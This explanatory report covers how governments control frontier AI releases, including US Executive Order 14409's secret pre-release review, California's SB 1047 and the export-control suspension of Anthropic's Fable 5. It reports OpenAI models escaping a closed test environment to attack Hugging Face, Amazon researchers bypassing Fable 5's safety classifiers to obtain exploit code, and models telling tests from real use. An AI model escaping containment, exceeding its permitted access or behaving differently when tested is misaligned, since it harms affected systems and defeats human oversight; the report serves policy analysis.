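# Government bodies that set and enforce release standards for frontier AI models

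## What it means for a government to control the release of an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the most advanced of its time. It can write prose, program computers and answer questions in many fields. Private companies build most of these models, and in most countries the company alone used to decide who could use one and when. Since 2025, several governments have given public bodies a say in that decision. Some of these bodies can only test a model, some can fine its developer, and a few can stop a release.

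Lawmakers need a more precise threshold than "near the highest level", and they have chosen different ones. The most common measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), commonly called SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the same number of operations, but only until the Commerce Department could settle on something better. The order's underlying definition was based on capability. It covered large models that perform well, or would after easy changes, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automatically finding and exploiting software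 flaws. Models that met this definition were covered even if their developers had added safeguards. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) also uses capability, with a classified threshold for hacking skill.

A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but compute is a crude guide to how dangerous the model will be. A capability threshold is closer to what people fear, although nobody can apply it until someone has tested the model.

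### Forms of release, and why published weights cannot come back

Releasing a model means making it available outside the company that developed it. The company may give access to a few selected partners, or it may let the public use the model over the internet while it runs on servers the company controls. It may also publish the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who downloads the weights and has the hardware can run the model without the company. A developer can also release a model in stages. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with hosted access for trusted partners or the public, and publishing the weights only once the developer is confident that they pose little risk to society at large.

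A company that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, limit that use, close an abuser's account, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. If the company publishes the model's weights, it loses all of these controls over each downloaded copy, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. Anyone with a copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to other software and pass on the result without the developer knowing.

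In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open release one-directional because a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. Several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models, which gives the point some weight. They also note that a fix reaches only the users who choose to install it.

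Open release can still be the right choice. It lets outside researchers check a company's claims, lets a hospital keep its patients' data on its own machines, and lets people adapt a model to languages that big companies neglect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) accept in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that such benefits may outweigh the added risk. The largest models also take a lot of hardware and skill to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of frontier models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

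If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous in its third week, a regulator can still order the developer to withdraw it from everyone. When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the regulator can control the release only by acting before publication.

### The separate powers

A release standard is a condition that a model or its developer must meet before or at release, such as a test result, a published safety report, or an official approval. Setting and enforcing one takes several powers, and different bodies can hold them.

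Suppose a company trains a model that finds software flaws better than nearly any human expert. A hospital could use it to repair its systems, and a criminal gang could use it to break into them. Someone first has to decide whether the rules cover this model. An intelligence agency is a natural candidate for this because it knows what foreign hackers can already do. Someone also has to write the standard, which means setting the hacking-test score at which a model needs extra safeguards and deciding which safeguards are sufficient. A standards institute may be better at this than an intelligence agency.

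Control also requires someone, perhaps a government laboratory, to obtain the unreleased model and test it. The company may hand the model over by agreement or because a statute compels it to. The terms of access matter because testers who get only the public version may end up measuring how often the model refuses requests rather than what it can do. When Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US government test their models, they agreed to supply versions with few or no guardrails, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*.

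The strongest power is to stop a release or attach conditions to it. A government can ban a release outright, delay it or limit who may be a customer. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, which the Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, called chaotic. Penalising breaches is a separate power, usually held by a prosecutor or a regulator that can impose fines. Under SB 53, California's later and milder law on frontier developers, companies report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while the Attorney General pursues civil penalties.

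A body that holds one of these powers depends on whoever holds the rest. If testers discover that the flaw-finding model can break into a power grid, they can warn the company and the minister, but the company may still release it if nobody has the power to stop it. An official who can block a model but cannot test it must rely on the developer's word or on rumour.

When a company can challenge a decision in court depends on the public body's powers. If the body has to sue before it can stop a model, a judge hears the company before any restriction takes effect. If the body can issue an order with immediate effect, the company has to obey first and argue later, and in a fast-moving market the delay may matter more to it than the eventual ruling. Secrecy also makes review harder, because a company can hardly contest a threshold it isn't allowed to read. Courts also enforce the limits of these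 bodies' powers. According to an analysis in Just Security, American judges would immediately block a compulsory permit system that lacked a plausible basis in statute.

### Approval before release and penalties after it

Under a licensing rule, an activity is unlawful until a public body permits it. The developer has to make the case for safety and then wait. A familiar example is new medicines, which in the US need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said in May 2026 that AI models that might create security holes should be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

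Under a penalty rule, the developer decides whether and when to release a model. The public body acts only after release, and only if the developer has broken a duty or caused harm. This is quicker and cheaper than requiring approval before release, and officials don't have to predict what might go wrong.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation, gives several reasons to doubt that liability after the fact is enough for frontier models. Liability usually requires proof of negligence, which the paper argues is very hard to assemble when even specialists understand the models poorly. The damage could also exceed everything the company owns, in which case the threat of paying for it stops working as a deterrent. And a company that does what its competitors do will seldom count as negligent, so it has little reason to invent better safeguards. These arguments apply more to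 lawsuits for harm than to fines for breaking a specific rule, which a regulator can impose before anyone gets hurt, but damage too large for the company to pay for is a problem in both cases.

Approval also has weaknesses. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential paper, argued that licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities and where other approaches looked inadequate, and that it might overburden developers of the models that existed then. It also warned that someone could steal or leak a model before its developer applied for a licence to deploy it, so it suggested a licence to develop models as a possible complement.

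An approval is also only as reliable as the tests behind it, and those tests have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

How much these weaknesses matter depends partly on how the model is released. A developer can still patch or withdraw a hosted model after release, so a penalty rule leaves room for correction. A fine for publishing dangerous weights may deter other companies, but it cannot recover the copies people have already downloaded. The case for requiring approval in advance is therefore much stronger for downloadable models than for hosted ones.

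### From the licensing proposals of 2023 to Mythos

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for AI legislation, described in Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. Its leading proposal was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. Companies building sophisticated models, or models for high-risk uses, would have had to register with this body, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The body could also have audited applicants, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. The framework would have given a single body most of the powers over the release of models, but Congress did not enact it.

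President Biden asked for much less. Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government how they protected their weights and how the models had done in red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. The companies submitted results from their own tests, although people often remember the order as a system of government testing. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) carries a correction on this point. The order did not give officials the power to block a release. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

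California had meanwhile nearly enacted a tougher law, SB 1047, which passed the legislature in August 2024. It would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down.

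The bill divided the powers among several parties. Legislators set the initial compute threshold, and a state agency would have updated it every year. Each developer would have written its own protocol, a private auditor would have checked compliance, and the Attorney General could have sued for penalties or asked a court for an injunction. The penalty for a first violation could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million.

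SB 1047 would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety and a representative of the open-source community. The board would have approved the agency's regulations, including the yearly thresholds, but not individual models. A developer could have released a model without anyone's permission, but would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days afterwards. The bill thus relied mainly on a prohibition enforced by penalties, and the injunction was the closest thing in it to a veto.

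Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and costliest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for where and for what purpose people used a model. He did not dispute the need for rules, and wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

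By contrast, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* compares that speech with what happened fourteen months later.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model similar to the flaw-finding one imagined above. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic chose not to offer the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to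 more than 40 others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

No American law had required that restraint. According to Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026), people in Washington worried that other developers would soon have similar models and might be less cautious. The White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from about 50 organisations to 120. Platformer reports that the main reason was security, but that the White House also doubted Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the larger group and the government, which Anthropic rejected. The administration thus tried to limit a model's distribution before it had any published procedure for doing so. By early May officials were discussing an executive order on pre-release review, an idea the administration had dismissed a year before.

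### The main views

Some people want security agencies to control releases because they think the gravest dangers are hacking and weapons, and that only these agencies have enough secret information to judge them. Others would have government experts test models and report their findings but leave the decision to the developer, which is roughly how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) work. Others prefer published duties for every large developer, enforced by a regulator such as the European Union's AI Office. Some want a public body to approve each model before release, as with medicines. Others would have private assessors, licensed and supervised by government, judge developers' safety practices. Opponents of any public veto hold that voluntary cooperation is enough, and that such a veto, even if created with good intentions,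 will "inevitably become a tool of political power", in the words of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

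## The case for control by national security agencies: the US pre-release review

Those who want security agencies to control releases point first to models like Mythos, whose ability to find flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. Governments have long restricted the sale of lasers, sensors and aircraft electronics because both civilians and armies use them. The Congressional Research Service similarly interprets Executive Order 14409 as an attempt at early oversight of a technology with civilian and military uses.

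Intelligence agencies know best what hackers can already do without such a model, because they know which security flaws foreign services exploit, which networks those services have entered, and which flaws American agencies have kept secret. They can hardly give that information to a civilian regulator to publish in its rules. There is also a case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just under the threshold, and a criminal who read them would learn which skills to look for in a stolen model.

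The executive branch can also act quickly, whereas Congress never enacted the 2023 licensing framework. In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued Anthropic a directive under export controls and gave it ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for records of the government's review.

In July, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions in five days. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic later confirmed its own models had done similar things three times. These incidents support the claim that some models can work as cyber weapons. They are weaker evidence for pre-release review, because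 OpenAI was still testing its models internally, and a check that starts shortly before release would probably have come too late.

### Who does what under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a review process. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, while CISA defends civilian government systems.

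These agencies need only consult the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy from the White House), the president's science adviser, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI, the government's civilian model-testing body, is part of NIST, so its experts can advise on the design but do not control it.

The agencies' first task was to create a classified process for measuring how good a model is at hacking, and to set the threshold at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA, and officials elsewhere in the Defense Department. NIST is not on this shorter list. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves them free to share very little. Because the process measures only hacking,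 it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

The other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its secrets. The order counts these days back from the date the developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", although press accounts often count them back from public release. A covered model can therefore go to the government first, then to selected organisations, and later to the public. The order doesn't limit how long the second stage can last, so a company could wait much longer than 30 days for a public launch. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review period, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

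The developer and the government are supposed to choose the trusted partners together, to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. Anthropic gave Mythos to software maintainers first for much the same reason. The order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate fixes for the flaws that such models find, and the White House launched it in July as GOLD EAGLE. Companies share information through it under liability protections that Congress has to keep renewing.

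Section 3 of the order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can decline to take part and release its model without breaking the order. Just Security notes that the order invokes no statute that could support a compulsory system.

Two of the order's general provisions weaken this assurance. One preserves every agency's existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's export controls. Under the other, no one has a right to enforce the order in court, so a company could not use it to sue if it thought officials were keeping its model past the 30-day limit.

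*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, nonetheless sees value in section 3. It argues that a workable mandatory regime would need a government benchmark that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and that such a benchmark is a sturdier basis for review than Biden's order. This may be right, but outsiders cannot check how good the benchmark is. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will have.

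### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to suspend its two newest models. Instead it began with a small group of trusted partners, saying the government had requested this. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, quotes the announcement and a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model widely the next day.

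The delay lasted 13 days, well within the 30 days the order allowed, although the framework did not yet exist. What officials did in that time is not public. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said the government had neither prepared for this work nor hired the experts it needed, and called the result an "almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Khan worked for a president of the other party, but his criticism bears directly on the case for security agencies, which rests on their expertise.

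Accounts differ on who chose OpenAI's partners. The company wrote only that it had told the government about their participation, whereas PYMNTS describes them as "approved by the administration".

Records that the government later listed in court proceedings suggest that officials do make choices of this kind. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 28 of them, nearly all emails, as notifying AI companies which trusted partners were cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says it is withholding them because the names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. So it appears that a company submits a list of customers and officials tell it which ones may have the model. This gives the government more control than the order's wording about collaboration implies. It also gives the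 National Cyber Director's office a working role in the process, although the order only has the agencies consult it.

The earliest of the 28 records dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the framework's date. It might equally concern GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Mythos 5, which at first became available again only to organisations that government agencies had designated.

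The White House, however, said on social media in early June that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to the law firm King & Spalding. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that Sean Cairncross, who holds that post, was still warning against overregulation in October and calling for closer collaboration with industry. His office had been handling the customer lists for more than three months by then.

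### Licensing in practice

Critics on the left and the right have concluded that the voluntary review is really a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, concedes that no single step created one, but argues that together the steps let the president determine what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. It considers the action against Anthropic an implicit threat to every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached a similar conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the programme would amount to involuntary preapproval.

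A detail from the settlement with Anthropic strengthens the case for control by national security agencies. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls, he wrote that the company had agreed to coordinate with the government on future models. At least one leading developer has therefore made a commitment that covers more than the models in dispute.

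Legally, though, the review is not licensing, because no known rule would have prohibited OpenAI from going ahead with its open launch on 26 June. Some cooperation can also be explained without a threat. Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, and a company may well want expert testers to find its model's dangers before criminals do.

The critics have a stronger case about the practical effect. OpenAI's main rival had just lost two models in an afternoon, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as an order. In one respect the informal system is harsher than ordinary licensing, because OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and no formal decision to appeal, both of which a licence applicant would normally have.

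The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may need to act against a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create an explicit, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Officials could still act with the speed that makes security agencies attractive, but they would have to justify their actions afterwards.

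### The framework that the White House withheld

The agencies met their deadline, at least formally, with a seven-page framework dated 31 July 2026. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was final. The next day the administration went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. Some people in the industry felt they had received little guidance, according to Mitchell's sources. Others thought this natural for a document that will change as the technology develops.

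The White House decided not to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would learn the details, which left other developers, researchers and allied governments without them. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two assessments are not independent. The question about foreign governments matters a good deal to Britain, whose AI Security Institute depends on access to American models.

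The framework is known to exempt open-weight models, those whose developers publish the weights. According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to end the exemption. It fits poorly with the security argument, because the review leaves out the models that a company cannot withdraw after release and covers only hosted models, which it can.

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of those taking part, and the legal basis for the review. On 1 September it sued the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments, and asked for an injunction to speed up disclosure. It argues that the government can apply the hidden rules to each new model release, so records disclosed after a lawsuit of normal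 length would describe decisions already made.

The government sent a first batch of 132 pages within two weeks, with almost all of the text blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in the pages beyond the names of two officials involved: Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer. That same month, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework itself and the documents that identify trusted partners.

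On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite an agreement struck with the nonprofit in September. The government withheld the framework, the partner emails and a draft of the executive order from May, which it had cited in answer to the request about legal authority. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal in the documents it reviewed in early November.

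Part of the government's justification is hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. One exemption it cited for withholding the framework covers national security information, but only material that officials have properly classified. In August, a White House official had defended withholding the framework by telling reporters that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the document afterwards, or it may contain details of the secret benchmark.

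The government also relied on an exemption that covers presidential communications and internal deliberation. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told Mitchell that the agencies carrying out the order have no executive privilege and that final decisions of this kind are "textbook public records".

### What secrecy protects, and whom it favours

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the framework is still evolving. National security is a persuasive reason to keep the benchmark secret. If the threshold were public, a foreign developer could learn what the NSA considers dangerous, and a domestic developer could aim just below the threshold. Defenders of the secrecy could make a similar case for withholding the partners' names, since thieves seeking access to a powerful hacking model would know which organisations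 to target.

The reasons for hiding the rest of the procedure seem weaker, because publishing how long a review lasts, what a company must hand over and how it can contest a decision would give a hacker almost no useful information. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Protect Democracy makes the same distinction in its request. It leaves out the classified tests and thresholds and asks for the terms of participation, the participants' identities and the criteria for granting access.

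Secret rules also favour companies that already know them. A developer that attended the August meeting can plan a launch around the review, while a newcomer may learn of a requirement only after building its model. Stan (2026) makes this objection in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Some smaller companies did attend, however, as did Nvidia, a major American developer of open models. Open-source developers are exempt from the review for now, but if the administration ends the exemption, they will face rules that others have already seen and discussed with officials.

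The choice of partners may matter even more, because it also affects companies that build no models. A bank with early access to a model that finds software flaws can repair its systems weeks before its rivals can. Its customers may be unaware of this advantage, and its rivals may not know why they were not given the same access. Protect Democracy complains that independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners. Excluding them would be strange for a programme meant to protect critical systems, since companies and governments everywhere rely on software these developers maintain.

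Favouritism is the gravest worry. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that makes one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. There is no public evidence that anyone has chosen partners this way. But because the criteria and the names are both secret, outsiders could not detect favouritism or clear the administration of a false accusation. Some critics are less willing to trust the administration because of its record of conflict with Anthropic.

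These objections have united groups from left and right that rarely agree. In September more than two dozen of them asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to Semafor. Several senators also wrote to the administration.

### The NSA's competing interests

The agency that decides which models are dangerous, the NSA, also wants to use them. Three days after signing the order, President Trump told the national security agencies in a memorandum to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". In August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The article describes the NSA's role in the testing programme as key.

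The NSA may be a better judge because its staff break into foreign networks for a living and can tell whether a model's hacking skill would matter in a real operation. But an agency that wants a capability for itself has a reason to keep it from others, and under the order the NSA's own director sets the threshold. The Congressional Research Service also warns that companies submitting models could face probing questions about design and training data, and that concentrating sensitive details in government systems could attract attackers. Such systems do get breached. In November 2026, Nextgov reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified intelligence system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

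In December the NSA's influence became an issue in research as well as releases, when press reports claimed that it had asked American AI companies to pause or narrow their work on cryptography. *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had. The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so it would have obvious reasons to care what AI discovers about them. Section 3 of the order covers access to models and provides no power to restrict research, so the order would not stop companies from refusing such a request, just as OpenAI could in principle have refused to limit GPT-5.6.

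### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump gave another intelligence official a prominent role in AI policy on 4 October 2026, a week after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, co-leads a new "Super Intelligence Force" with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection and competition regulator (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its 120-day deadline falls at the start of February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

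So far the task force has no known power to approve, delay or stop a release. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 names neither of the task force's leaders, and it leaves the director of the NSA to designate covered models. But Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and could influence the review through that position. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers or compete unfairly, but those powers are poorly suited to judging whether a model is too good at hacking to release.

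## Whether export-control law lets the Commerce Department stop a model

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw two models. If that law lets the department switch off a model running on American servers, the United States already has a body that can stop a release. If it doesn't, Anthropic complied because of a threat that the department might have struggled to defend in court.

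### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with more safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

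Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around the safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

People still disagree about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could identify them too. Every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting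 its position.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered its own foreign employees, and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick wrote that the models might reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

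Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in the time available. An IP address may show that a user is in Ohio, but not whether they are American or a visiting French engineer, whom the order covered. So Anthropic shut both models down worldwide, for Americans as well as foreigners. UK AISI lost access while it was still testing them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data. A similar order might therefore not always cut off Americans too.

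Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. His new letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), allowed Mythos 5 to go to named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests.

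Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's reading of the 30 June letter, lists three commitments Anthropic made as conditions of the settlement: to look for and deal with security risks, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on standards for current and future releases. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change". He set no criteria for reimposing it and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

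### How export controls reach software and people

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and an exporter checks whether its product needs a licence for a given destination. The rules cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless (2026) bases the government's case on this coverage, reasoning that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability the system exists to govern.

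BIS can bypass the list by sending an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a stated item or transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS has sent such letters to the chip maker Nvidia about sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used them fairly regularly for semiconductor sales to particular buyers that might be involved with weapons of mass destruction. No earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

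The order could apply inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner there, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. An engineer who shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague in California may therefore need the same licence as one who sends the design to China. Lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign for this purpose.

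Lutnick cited two provisions. The military-intelligence rule, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The emerging-technology provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

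The military-intelligence rule fits poorly with an order that covered Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave officials some factual basis to fear diversion, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

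The emerging-technology provision fits better because it isn't tied to a list of countries and its interim controls can include informing a person that a licence is required. But it applies to technologies that several departments have identified together, and it covers only their export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Both provisions therefore leave open whether letting a customer use a hosted model counts as an export.

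### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

If a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the text travels to Anthropic's servers, the model computes a reply, and the reply travels back. The model's weights, source code and design stay where they were.

For a customer inside the United States, the government has to show a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one, because neither necessarily reveals the underlying technology. The Harvard essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with a model as a release.

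BIS's own advice on cloud services also counts against the government. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that companies across the industry rely on these opinions, which are still on BIS's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Critics of the June order argue that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The bill is some evidence for their view, though legislators sometimes pass bills just to settle a doubt.

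The rules on ordinary software provide another analogy. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the original. A customer of a hosted model gets less than object code, because the program never leaves the company. The analogy is mainly useful for foreigners inside the United States, because sending object code abroad can still be an export. The opinions on cloud services matter more for the customer in Toronto.

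The government could reply that access to a model is equivalent to a transfer because it allows distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic would find this argument awkward to dismiss, since it has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. But distillation takes a large, deliberate effort that most customers never attempt. If BIS doesn't count the possibility of reverse engineering as a release of source code, it is hard to see why it should count the possibility of distillation as a release of a model.

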